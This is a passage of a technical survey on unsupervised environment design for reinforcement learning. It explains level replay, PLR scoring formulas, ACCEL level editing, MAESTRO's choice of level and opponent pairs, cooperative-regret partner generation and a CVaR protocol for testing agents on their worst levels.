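| Competing level-replay method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

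The competing method is robust prioritised level replay in the first two columns and ACCEL in the third.

Adding both two-way cloning and an entropy bonus raised PAIRED's average return on all 20 circuits. This version beat level replay on 19 of them, and its lowest result on any circuit was 512, compared with 228 for level replay.

In the mazes, the entropy bonus helped under both block budgets, while cloning without it could make performance worse. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the students were already about equally good in the sparse 25-block mazes, so there was no reason for the antagonist to copy the protagonist. Cloning may also reduce the performance gap between the students, which the teacher's reward depends on.

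The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. With 25 blocks, adding two-way cloning to the entropy bonus raised success from 67% to 86% in a small corridor maze and from 68% to 79% in a large one, but lowered it from 68% to 14% in a maze of sixteen rooms. Each method has only five runs, so chance may account for some of these changes, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the added cloning reduced failures in one kind of maze and increased them in another.

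Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned teacher with one that randomly edits stored mazes and scores them by the gap between the students. This raised success with 0–60 blocks from 21% to 50%, nearly as much as the entropy bonus did. Much of PAIRED's weakness in mazes therefore seems to come from the difficulty of training a network to build them.

The comparison may favor the modified versions of PAIRED, because Mediratta and colleagues tuned the entropy and cloning settings but used default settings for plain PAIRED in at least the 25-block mazes. They also used three of the circuits and three of the test mazes to help choose settings, so the results on those are not fully independent.

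Cloning helps a protagonist that has fallen behind, and an entropy bonus helps a teacher that has stopped exploring. But cloning cannot pass on a skill that the antagonist lacks, such as using a key, and an entropy bonus exposes such a failure only if one of the students happens to solve the level. Gilewicz and colleagues found that plain PAIRED was among the leading methods on only one of five simulated quadrupeds, though the version with two-way cloning also did well on another.

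## How do level replay and level editing build a curriculum?

PAIRED's main weakness is that it has to train a network to build levels, which prioritised level replay (PLR) avoids. PLR draws levels at random and selects only which of them the student should play again. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) tested the method mainly on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that build each level from a random seed. PLR works with any simulator that can rebuild a level from its seed, and requires no knowledge of how the simulator does so.

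### How PLR chooses a level

At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays one from its level buffer, a store of past levels. Each stored level has a score that estimates how much the student can still learn there, and PLR updates the score whenever the student plays the level. The chance of replaying level i combines two terms:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

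The first term depends on the score and the second on staleness, the time since the student last played the level:

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σⱼ (c − C_j)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The number of episodes so far is c, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. The temperature β controls how strongly PLR favours the top ranks, and ρ sets the weight of staleness. Here is a made-up buffer of four levels, with β = ρ = 0.3, the values from the later maze experiments.

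| Level | Score | Rank | Episodes since last played | P_S | P_C | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 63.2% |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 13.6% |
| C | 0.29 | 3 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 7.6% |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 15.6% |

Level D has the lowest score but is the second most likely choice, because the student has gone longest without playing it. With these settings, the top-ranked level would get about 61% of the replays even in a buffer of 4,000 levels. A level rarely stays on top for long, since its score usually falls as the student learns it.

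PLR includes a staleness term because a level's score describes the student when it last played that level, and the student may have improved or lost the skill since then. In Procgen, PLR raised test returns only when it used both the score and staleness terms.

When the buffer is full, a new level can replace only the level with the lowest chance of replay, and only if the new level has the higher score. In the example, level C has the lowest chance of replay, so PLR would discard a new level with a score of 0.2, even though D's score is only 0.05.

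### Why harder levels rise to the top

The original score uses the value function V, which PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the return from the current state onwards. The error at step t is the difference between what happened and what V predicted:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Adding up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, with later ones counting for less, gives the advantage estimate:

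A_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. PLR scores a level by the average absolute value of A_t over the episode.

PLR most often replays levels that the student solves only some of the time, because its prediction errors are largest there. Its errors are small on levels it always solves or always fails, since it soon learns to predict the outcome. As the student masters the replayed levels, some harder levels come within reach and its errors on them grow, so PLR replays those more often. This produces a curriculum without requiring levels to be labeled by difficulty.

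Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel checked this in mazes graded by difficulty, without giving PLR the grades. Over training, PLR shifted its replays towards the harder grades. In the hardest set of mazes, a useful curriculum took about 4,000 updates to appear. After that, a student using PLR on only 6,000 of those mazes did better on new ones than a student trained on random draws from all of the roughly 4 billion.

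In Procgen, the students trained on 200 levels per game, then played unseen ones. PLR raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, and the average did not fall in any game. PLR changes only the choice of levels, so it combines easily with other methods. The leading image-augmentation method alone gained 30%, and adding PLR raised the gain to 76%.

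### Two stand-ins for regret

A student that does worse than predicted raises the score just as much as one that does better, so the size of the value errors does not measure regret. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that, in the long run, this score can favour policies with erratic results. They use two other scores that come closer to regret without needing to know the best possible return.

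Positive value loss (PVL) keeps only the cases where the student did better than predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction at each step with R_max, the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

In both formulas, T is the length of the episode. For tasks that give rewards throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the prediction at the start, which gives R_max − V(s₀).

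The made-up cases below show how the two scores behave. The only reward comes at the end of the episode, there is no discounting (γ = λ = 1), and the predicted return is the same at every step. The best possible return is 0.9, except on the impossible level.

| Level | Latest return | R_max | Predicted return | PVL | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved half the time, latest attempt succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
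| Solved half the time, latest attempt fails | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always solved, prediction too low | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PVL depends on how the latest attempt happened to go, while MaxMC still reflects an earlier success. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that MaxMC needs enough attempts for R_max to approach the best possible return. Both scores also depend on the value function, and when its prediction is too low, the agent appears to have more to learn on a level it has already mastered.

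The last two rows show that a solvable level the student has never solved scores no higher than an impossible one, a weakness much like PAIRED's. The scores can only distinguish the two once the student happens to succeed on the solvable level, perhaps with skills from other levels. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that in practice the scores correlate with the student's success rate rather than with regret.

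### Robust PLR and the dual curriculum theorem

The original PLR trains the student on both new random levels and replayed ones. Robust PLR's only change is to stop updating the student's policy on new levels, which the student plays only so that the method can score them. If half of all episodes are replays, the student learns from only half of its experience.

Jiang and colleagues arrived at this change by treating PLR as a game with two teachers. With probability p, the student gets a level from a teacher that maximises its regret. Otherwise, it gets one from a teacher that chooses at random. Suppose all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is higher than the best achievable value by at most

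2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

The proof compares the full mixture of levels with the regret-seeking teacher's levels alone. Leaving out the random levels changes a policy's expected return by at most (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻). This may lower the student's return and raise another policy's, so the other policy's return can exceed the student's by up to twice this amount.

With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 2(1 − p). At p = 0.5 it equals 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At p = 0.9 it is 0.2, and at p = 1 it is zero. Robust PLR aims for p = 1 by training only on replayed levels.

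Training on random levels can make a student less robust, as a simplified version of an example from the paper shows. Suppose two special levels each have a specialist policy that gets a return of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Switching at random between the specialists gives a regret of 0.5 on each special level, and no policy has a lower worst case. Two other policies each get just over 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and just over 0.25 on each of a great many ordinary levels. At p = 0.5, these two have a slightly higher average return than the specialists because almost every random level is ordinary. But a student that switches at random between them gets only about 0.25 on each special level, so its largest regret is about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

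Like PAIRED's theorems, this one applies only at equilibrium, and it assumes a teacher that maximises regret exactly. In practice, PLR uses a proxy for regret, chooses a share ρ of its replays by how long ago each level was last played, and can replay only levels that random sampling has already found.

### REPAIRED

Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED) replaces the random generator in robust PLR with PAIRED's teacher. The protagonist and the antagonist play each new level without learning from it, and the gap between their returns trains the teacher. In the remaining episodes, each student trains on a level from its own buffer. The teacher's training objective and the replay buffers both favor high-regret levels, so at equilibrium the protagonist has a minimax regret policy regardless of the proportion of new to replayed levels.

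### Mazes and racing circuits

The 25-block maze and CarRacing experiments in the previous section also tested both versions of PLR. The table shows their average maze scores and circuit returns alongside those of the other methods.

| Method | Mazes | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

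Adding replay to PAIRED, which gives REPAIRED, helped a great deal, but REPAIRED still did no better than random levels. Selecting from random levels worked better than learning to build levels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, in which case random search has a good chance of finding useful levels. The mazes that PLR replayed had longer and longer solutions as training went on, even though the random generator did not change.

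At 250 million steps, robust PLR had made half as many policy updates as PLR. After 500 million steps, when it had matched PLR's number of updates, its average score across the test mazes rose to 0.7, significantly above both PLR and domain randomisation. In a maze of sixteen rooms, robust PLR scored only 0.8 at 250 million steps, against 1.0 for PLR and 0.9 for domain randomisation, but it reached 1.0 with the longer training. Jiang and colleagues had tuned their settings on three of the eight test mazes.

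The circuits provide better evidence that the method reduced failures overall. Robust PLR had a higher average return than domain randomisation on all 20, by at least 91 points. Ordinary PLR scored lower than domain randomisation on three circuits, but the differences were within the margin of error. A circuit's average could still hide a corner that the agent used to take well and now takes badly.

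Jiang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent, a published driving agent with a more elaborate vision system and over 400 times as much training. It averaged 477 points and beat robust PLR on 10 of the 20 circuits. However, its returns ranged from 835 in Monaco to −192 on the American circuit, while robust PLR's lowest average on any circuit was 228. We would hope for this better worst-case result from training on high-regret levels, though AttentionAgent's results come from a single training run.

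In CarRacing, the staleness weight ρ was 0.7, so staleness determined most of the replays. PLR must have done much of its selection earlier, when choosing which tracks to keep in the buffer.

### ACCEL edits the levels it keeps

PLR can keep a good level but cannot modify it to make a better one. If a maze with three long corridors has high regret, a maze with four might be even more useful, but PLR can only find one by random sampling, which takes longer when the level space is larger.

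Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues added editing to robust PLR in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. Their method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), usually starts from very simple levels, such as empty rooms or nearly flat ground. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose stored levels by score and staleness, as in PLR, and train the student on them.
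2. Copy some of these levels and make a few random changes to each copy.
3. Let the student play the edited copies without learning from them, and score each copy by PVL.
4. Add a copy to the buffer if its score is high enough.

In a minority of rounds, 20% in the mazes and 10% for the walker, ACCEL scores a fresh level from the generator instead.

In the mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues edit only the replayed levels that the student now solves with little regret, rather than every replayed level. The student has little left to learn from these levels, but an edit may make them challenging again. They make five changes to each maze they edit, adding or removing a block or moving the goal each time.

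ACCEL takes the idea of editing levels from POET, but it replaces POET's hand-set score limits with estimated regret and trains one student instead of a population. It relies on similar levels having similar regret. This is often true, but one new block can close the only route to the goal. The resulting maze will usually get a low regret estimate, because the student can't do better there than it predicts.

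The designer's choice of edits also limits which levels ACCEL can reach. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used ACCEL in the mazes with the mouse and the cheese, none of their edits could turn a maze with the cheese in the usual corner into one with the cheese elsewhere, so new mazes of the rare second kind had to come from the generator.

Editing can also fill the buffer with variants of the same few levels. In a small grid with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no fresh levels with a buffer of 10,000 that did. Descendants of ten starting levels made up a much larger share of the top levels in the smaller buffer, and the student trained on it did worse on test levels.

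### One level through many edits

The lava grid measures 7 by 7 cells, and touching lava ends the episode with no reward. One series of edits began with a level where the student had a direct path to the goal. Over many edits, ACCEL added lava around the path until only a narrow corridor remained. Later edits filled in the corridor, and the student had to find a way around. Each of these levels had high estimated regret when ACCEL stored it, so the student was still learning from it.

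Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the same process in a maze. They saved copies of the student after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates, then tested all four on the 27th, 45th, 53rd and 63rd generations of one level. All four could solve generation 27, where the copy from 5,000 updates had the highest PVL and so the most to learn. By generation 63, only the copies from 15,000 and 20,000 updates got a high return.

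They repeated this test with 20 levels from the final buffer and their ancestors. The student at 5,000 updates could reliably solve only mazes with few blocks and short solutions. The student at 20,000 updates solved almost all the mazes, old and new, so it had kept its earlier skills, at least on these levels.

### Maze results

For the main maze test, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained five students per method for 20,000 updates. Domain randomisation and robust PLR used random mazes of up to 60 blocks. They started ACCEL from either these random mazes or empty rooms. The table shows the average success rate over 12 test mazes and some individual results.

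| Maze | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, empty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 45% | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| Maze | 43% | 54% | 52% | 72% |
| Large corridor | 64% | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Small corridor | 100% | 89% | 88% | 100% |
| Four rooms | 77% | 64% | 90% | 72% |
| Average of all 12 | 62% | 71% | 88% | 90% |

Both versions of ACCEL had significantly higher averages than robust PLR. The version that starts from empty rooms did better than domain randomisation in ten mazes, equally well in one and slightly worse in the four-rooms maze. Robust PLR had a higher average than domain randomisation but did worse in the small corridor and four-rooms mazes. Each method had five runs, and results differed widely between runs, so these lower scores in single mazes may be due to chance.

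ACCEL plays more levels than robust PLR for the same number of updates, so the gain might come from extra searching rather than from editing. A shorter experiment tested this by replacing each edited copy with another random maze. The average success rate fell from 79% to 58%, which suggests that editing caused the improvement. A network that learned to make edits with high PVL reached 74%, no better than random edits.

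The students also faced mazes far larger than any in training. In random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, ACCEL solved 53% and robust PLR 25%, while the other methods failed. At 101 by 101 cells, the two versions of ACCEL solved only 7% and 8%, against 4% for robust PLR. The successful students had learned to follow the wall on their left. This rule works in any maze whose walls are all connected, which explains how it could carry over to larger mazes. However, a student that relies on it could circle a free-standing block of wall without ever reaching the goal.

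### The walker, and a comparison with POET

Parker-Holder and colleagues then trained ACCEL on POET's two-legged walker, with eight terrain settings, including stairs. Each edit makes three changes to a terrain, each raising or lowering one setting by a small step, as in POET. The table gives average returns over ten runs of 30,000 updates. A return of 300 counts as solving a terrain.

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, easy start |
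|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 304 | 317 | 318 |
| Mixed obstacles | 83 | 163 | 236 |
| Stairs | 48 | 59 | 92 |
| Gaps | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stumps | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| Rough ground | 127 | 212 | 249 |
| Average | 103 | 141 | 203 |

ACCEL improved on every terrain without getting worse on flat ground. Starting from easy levels mattered much more here than in the mazes, probably because most random terrain is too hard for a beginner. A student that keeps falling may learn to stand still, as some agents in the POET experiments did. The easy start may also explain much of the benefit on other robots. Gilewicz and colleagues tested five quadrupeds, and on two of them the leading methods on random terrain all trained on easy levels, whether or not they selected those levels by score.

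None of the students solved any of the terrains with obstacles. To see how well the learning algorithm could do, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained an identical PPO agent directly on the mixed obstacles for a billion steps. It scored 239, about the same as ACCEL's 236, so the remaining failures on that terrain may be due more to the algorithm or network size than to the choice of levels.

To compare ACCEL with POET, "Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design" removed stairs from the level space and trained for 50,000 updates. It graded terrain by the 2019 POET paper's thresholds for stumps, gaps and roughness. Reaching all three thresholds from ACCEL's easiest starting level takes at least 30 increases to the terrain settings, or ten generations of three changes each. Even so, terrains that met all three, labeled "extremely challenging", made up a growing share of ACCEL's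 replay buffer, although ACCEL doesn't reward novelty as POET does.

The student could not yet cross most of these terrains. On new terrain of the same grade, ACCEL's students succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for robust PLR. The buffer's contents therefore cannot be compared directly with POET's results, which counted only terrains that an agent had solved.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also recreated six of POET's hardest terrains from their published settings. ACCEL's average success rate was between 0% and 3% on five of them and 12% on the sixth. Nine of the ten students solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. Their test was harder than the one POET's agents faced, because the layout changed with every attempt, while each POET agent had trained on a single fixed layout. POET's successes also came from three runs of 20 agents each, and nobody knows whether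 any single agent could have solved more than one of the terrains.

The difference in compute is much clearer. ACCEL's main walker runs each used about 2.07 billion simulation steps on a single graphics processor. The earlier figure of less than 0.5% of POET's steps is based on this total, although Parker-Holder and colleagues give a lower figure, less than 0.05%, in their introduction.

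## What changes when a failure depends on the other agents?

In most of the experiments so far, the student acted alone, so its regret depended only on its policy and the level. In a game with other agents, regret also depends on how they behave. An empty arena can be dangerous against an opponent that charges straight ahead, while winding corridors may be harder against one that hides and waits. A teacher looking for the student's failures therefore has to choose a co-player (an opponent or a partner) as well as a level.

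### The worst level and the worst opponent may not form the worst pair

With a co-player π′, regret compares the student with the best policy for that level and that co-player:

Regret(π, θ, π′) = U(π\*, π′, θ) − U(π, π′, θ)

The made-up table below gives a student's regret on two levels against two opponents.

| | Open arena | Winding corridors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging opponent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
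| Hiding opponent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

A teacher that chose the level and the opponent separately, picking whichever had the highest average regret, would choose the corridors and the charging opponent, which together give a regret of 0.5. It would miss the worst pair, the charging opponent in the open arena, where the regret is 0.8.

In a two-by-two table of opponents and levels without ties, at least one of the separate choices always belongs to the pair with the highest regret. In larger tables, both can be wrong. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three opponents and four levels, where choosing the opponent and the level separately leads to a pair with a regret of 0.4, although another pair has 0.6.

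### How MAESTRO chooses pairs

Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning (MAESTRO) extends robust PLR to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Agents often learn such games by self-play, against a copy of themselves. This is a problem for level replay because the copy changes as the student learns, so the regret stored for a level, which was measured against an earlier copy, soon becomes outdated.

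MAESTRO instead keeps a population of frozen past versions of the student and gives each one its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels. Training repeats four steps:

1. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret.
2. In about half of the episodes, it replays a level from that opponent's buffer, using scores and staleness as in PLR, and the student learns from the game.
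3. In the other episodes, it draws a random level. The student plays the opponent there without learning, and the level enters that opponent's buffer if the estimated regret is high enough.
4. At intervals, MAESTRO adds a frozen copy of the current student to the population, with an empty buffer.

Every opponent keeps a small chance of selection, which also helps the student keep its ability to beat earlier versions of itself. With ten opponents and the published settings, the top opponent would play 91% of the games and each of the others 1%.

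MAESTRO estimates regret with MaxMC or PVL, so, like PLR, it can overlook a level where the student has lost every game to a beatable opponent.

### What the equilibrium result covers

Samvelyan and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium between the student and a teacher that chooses a mixture of levels and opponents to maximise regret, the student's policy is part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium for games with private information. Here the opponent knows the exact level, as if it had played there many times, while the student has only its usual observations. If both players can see the whole level, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on every level in the mixture, because it can recognise each level and treat it separately.

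The opponent with the highest regret is not always the one that plays best against the student, although the proof assumes it is. Suppose the student can make a safe or a bold move on a level. Against a strong opponent, the safe move returns 0 and the bold one −1. Against a weak opponent, the safe move returns 1 and the bold one 10. A student trained with minimax regret plays the bold move 90% of the time, because playing safe against the weak opponent would give up 9 points. The strong opponent then wins 0.9 points per game on average, although the student could have held it to zero by always playing safe, as it would at a Nash equilibrium. Missed chances to exploit a weak opponent count as failures under regret, so reducing regret can make the student easier for a strong opponent to beat.

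MAESTRO's opponents are also weaker than those in the theorem. They are past students that no longer adapt and have no special knowledge of the level, so the current student never trains against a strategy that no earlier student used. There may also be few of them. The fictitious self-play baseline, described below, saved a copy of its agent every 8,000 updates in LaserTag. If MAESTRO did the same, it had only about five past opponents by the end of a run.

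### LaserTag and MultiCarRacing

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two games. In LaserTag, two agents move around a grid with walls, and each sees only the 5 by 5 cells in front of it. The first to hit its opponent with a laser gets 1 point, the opponent loses 1, and the episode ends. Training levels range from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 cells, with walls on up to half of the cells.

MultiCarRacing puts two cars on a CarRacing track, where they can block and push each other. The first car to reach each tile earns twice as much as the second. Both cars can gain reward, so the game is not strictly zero-sum and the theorem does not cover it.

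The six baselines combined two ways of choosing levels, domain randomisation and robust PLR, with three ways of choosing opponents:

- Self-play uses a copy of the current student.
- Fictitious self-play draws evenly from all its past versions.
- Prioritised fictitious self-play favours the past versions that beat it most often.

Agents from each method then played agents from every other method on levels that none of them had trained on.

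| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |
| Updates per run | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Test levels | 13 hand-designed arenas | 21 Formula One tracks |
| Games per pair of methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments. In LaserTag, the self-play methods led early because they update the policy more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, it outperformed each of the six baselines and spent less time on the grass. In a comparison across four arenas and three tracks, MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists trained only on the test level.

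In both games, MAESTRO beat the baseline that combines robust PLR with prioritised fictitious self-play. This comparison is the closest test of choosing levels and opponents as pairs, because the baseline looks for hard levels and hard opponents separately. MAESTRO also did better than versions of itself that picked opponents at random or by win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues also measured the trained student's regret on 16 random levels against every stored opponent. In both games, the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret again did not form the pair with the highest regret.

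The LaserTag curriculum suggests why. MAESTRO first chose larger and larger grids, which were hard to navigate. After stronger opponents joined the population, it moved to smaller grids with dense walls, where the players meet sooner. Large mazes had lower regret against these opponents.

These tournaments measure average strength against agents from seven training methods. None of those agents were trained specifically to beat MAESTRO's student, the way attackers have been trained to beat Go programs, so the results don't show how many exploitable failures remained.

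### Regret when the players share a reward

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. A teacher that rewards a partner for lowering the student's return will produce a partner that refuses to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) illustrates this with a small game in which one of the partner's actions takes a point from both players whatever the student does. A partner trained to hurt the student always chooses that action, and the student learns nothing from it.

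Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, use a cooperative version of regret:

Cooperative regret = U(partner, best response) − U(partner, student)

The best response to a partner is the policy that achieves the most with that partner. A partner that no policy can work with produces zero regret, just like an unsolvable maze.

Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose a student and its partner must each pick one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. A student that cannot tell in advance which partner it has will fail with at least one of them some of the time.

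*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best response with a copy of the partner. This avoids training another agent but can underestimate regret. In the example, a partner that always takes the first object fails when paired with its copy. If the student also takes the first object, the estimated regret is zero, even though a student that took the second would succeed every time.

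Even when regret is computed exactly, selecting partners for high regret can reward sabotage. A partner could begin with a secret signal, cooperate fully with anyone who answers correctly, and block the kitchen for everyone else. The student's regret with this partner would be very high because the best response includes the correct answer, which the student doesn't know. After one wrong answer, nothing the student does for the rest of the episode matters.

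### How ROTATE limits sabotage

ROTATE trains a student for ad hoc teamwork, or working with unfamiliar partners. In each round, it freezes the student and trains a new partner together with a best response to that partner. It then adds the partner to a store and trains the student with partners drawn evenly from the whole store.

To discourage sabotage, ROTATE measures regret from states throughout the episode as well as from the start. It lets the student and the partner play for a while, then replaces the student with the best response. If the best response can still do well, the partner was merely difficult. If it cannot, the partner has made success impossible. The partner's training objective is

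J = 2 · E[regret] + λ₁ · E₁[U(partner, best response)] + λ₂ · E₂[U(partner, best response)]

Half of the states used for the regret term come from games with the student, and E₁ averages over these. The other half come from games with the best response, and E₂ averages over those. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how cooperative the partner has to be. If average returns could range from 0 to 100, weights adding up to 6 would guarantee that the best response averages at least 75 across all these states, provided training finds the partner with the highest possible J.

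Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game where either player can end the episode, which hurts both. Partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game were almost certain to end the episode in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never ended it.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every partner to be a best response to at least one possible policy. To enforce this, they train the partner only for its own reward, alongside a helper agent that learns to steer it towards behaviour that exposes the student's weaknesses. They also apply this approach to PAIRED, which they use to design co-players instead of levels. Wang and colleagues note that such a partner can still commit sabotage in situations that its chosen teammate never reaches.

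### Results with unfamiliar partners

The main experiments used a foraging game and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each student trained in a single kitchen, so only the partners varied. Wang and colleagues tested each student with 9 to 13 new partners per task. The table shows each method's score with its worst test partner. A score of 1 is the estimated best return possible with that partner. CoMeDi trains on partners that work well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, while "minimax" generates partners that minimise the student's return.

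| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROTATE also had the highest average return on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. With the worst partner, its lead was tiny in two tasks, and it got less than half of the achievable return in four of the five kitchens.

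In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has everything needed to work alone, so learning to cope with a hostile partner is useful. The minimax student's average there was high, but it did better with scripted and somewhat adversarial partners than with cooperative ones, which should have been the easiest to work with.

Chaudhary and colleagues prevent sabotage in a different way. Their method, GOAT, first trains a generative model on games between cooperative agents and then freezes it. The teacher searches only among partners the model can generate for the one with the highest regret, so it can't invent a saboteur, but it also can't find failures with partners the model can't generate. When the teacher searched for the lowest return instead, it kept choosing unproductive partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best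 method in a kitchen with two possible recipes, but the difference in Counter Circuit was not significant.

### Varying partners and layouts together

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO to choose both partners and kitchen layouts in Overcooked, selecting them by lowest return instead of regret. The adapted method outperformed the original MAESTRO on all five unseen layouts, in tests with a simulated human partner and three training runs.

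This seems to conflict with the poor results of minimax training elsewhere, but the teacher had few ways to make success impossible. A path-finding algorithm had checked that agents could reach everything they needed in each of the 6,000 training layouts, and the partners were past versions of a student trained to cooperate. A low return was therefore more likely to mean a fixable failure than it would be if the teacher could create saboteurs.

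Another approach varies both the partner and the environment without looking for failures. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that training on many layouts with a single partner helped agents work with new people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six agents by self-play across random layouts, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent on random pairings of these partners and layouts. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what the partner will do.

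In a task where two agents must meet at the same goal, the layout-only method handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. Agents trained with varied partners on one layout failed once the goals moved. The combined method also had the highest average score with 73 human players in two Overcooked kitchens that it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with MAESTRO, ROTATE or GOAT, so their results do not show whether choosing the pairs by regret would have worked better than choosing them at random.

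## How can an agent be tested on its worst environments?

Most of the scores so far are averages over a few hand-designed levels, such as 12 mazes or 20 racing circuits. They show whether an agent can handle tasks that people find interesting, like getting through a spiral. Rutherford and colleagues argue that these tests don't measure robustness. The choice of levels is arbitrary, so success on them may not represent success in general. The tests also don't check UED's main claim, that its agents cope with the worst levels that are still solvable.

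An agent that always fails on 1% of levels and always solves the rest has the same 99% average success rate as an agent that fails 1% of its attempts on every level. A test on 12 randomly drawn levels would include at least one level that the first agent always fails only 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²). Choosing the 12 levels by hand changes these odds, but nobody knows by how much or in which direction.

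### The CVaR protocol

Rutherford and colleagues replace the hand-designed set with a large random sample, and score each agent on the part of the sample where it does worst. Their measure is based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which investors use to describe the average loss in the worst cases. The protocol has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are all solvable.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level and record its success rate.
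3. Pick the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and average its success in the new episodes.

The quantity to estimate is the average true success rate on the k worst levels, where k is α% of the sample and p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … are the success rates in order:

CVaR = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

At α = 100%, this is the ordinary average. At α = 1%, it averages only the 100 worst levels, where the first agent above would score about 0 and the second 0.99. If success is the only reward and every level in the sample has some policy that always solves it, the student's regret on a level is 1 − p. As α shrinks, the CVaR therefore approaches 1 minus the largest regret in the sample, which is the value minimax regret training tries to raise.

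The choice of α can change the conclusion. In a simulated robot navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that all methods did about equally well at α = 100% and differed only on their worst levels. In mazes, most methods also scored similarly on the usual hand-designed set but differed on the worst random levels, where a method that trains on levels the student solves only some of the time scored highest. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) later reported results from both kinds of test for mazes.

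### Why the levels must be solvable

Without the first step's filter, the worst levels would mostly be impossible. If 5% of random mazes had no path to the goal, every agent would score 0 at α = 1%, and even a perfect agent would score only 0.5 at α = 10%. Rutherford and colleagues saw the same problem in training. A teacher that favoured levels with the lowest success rate worked well when restricted to solvable levels, but badly without that restriction.

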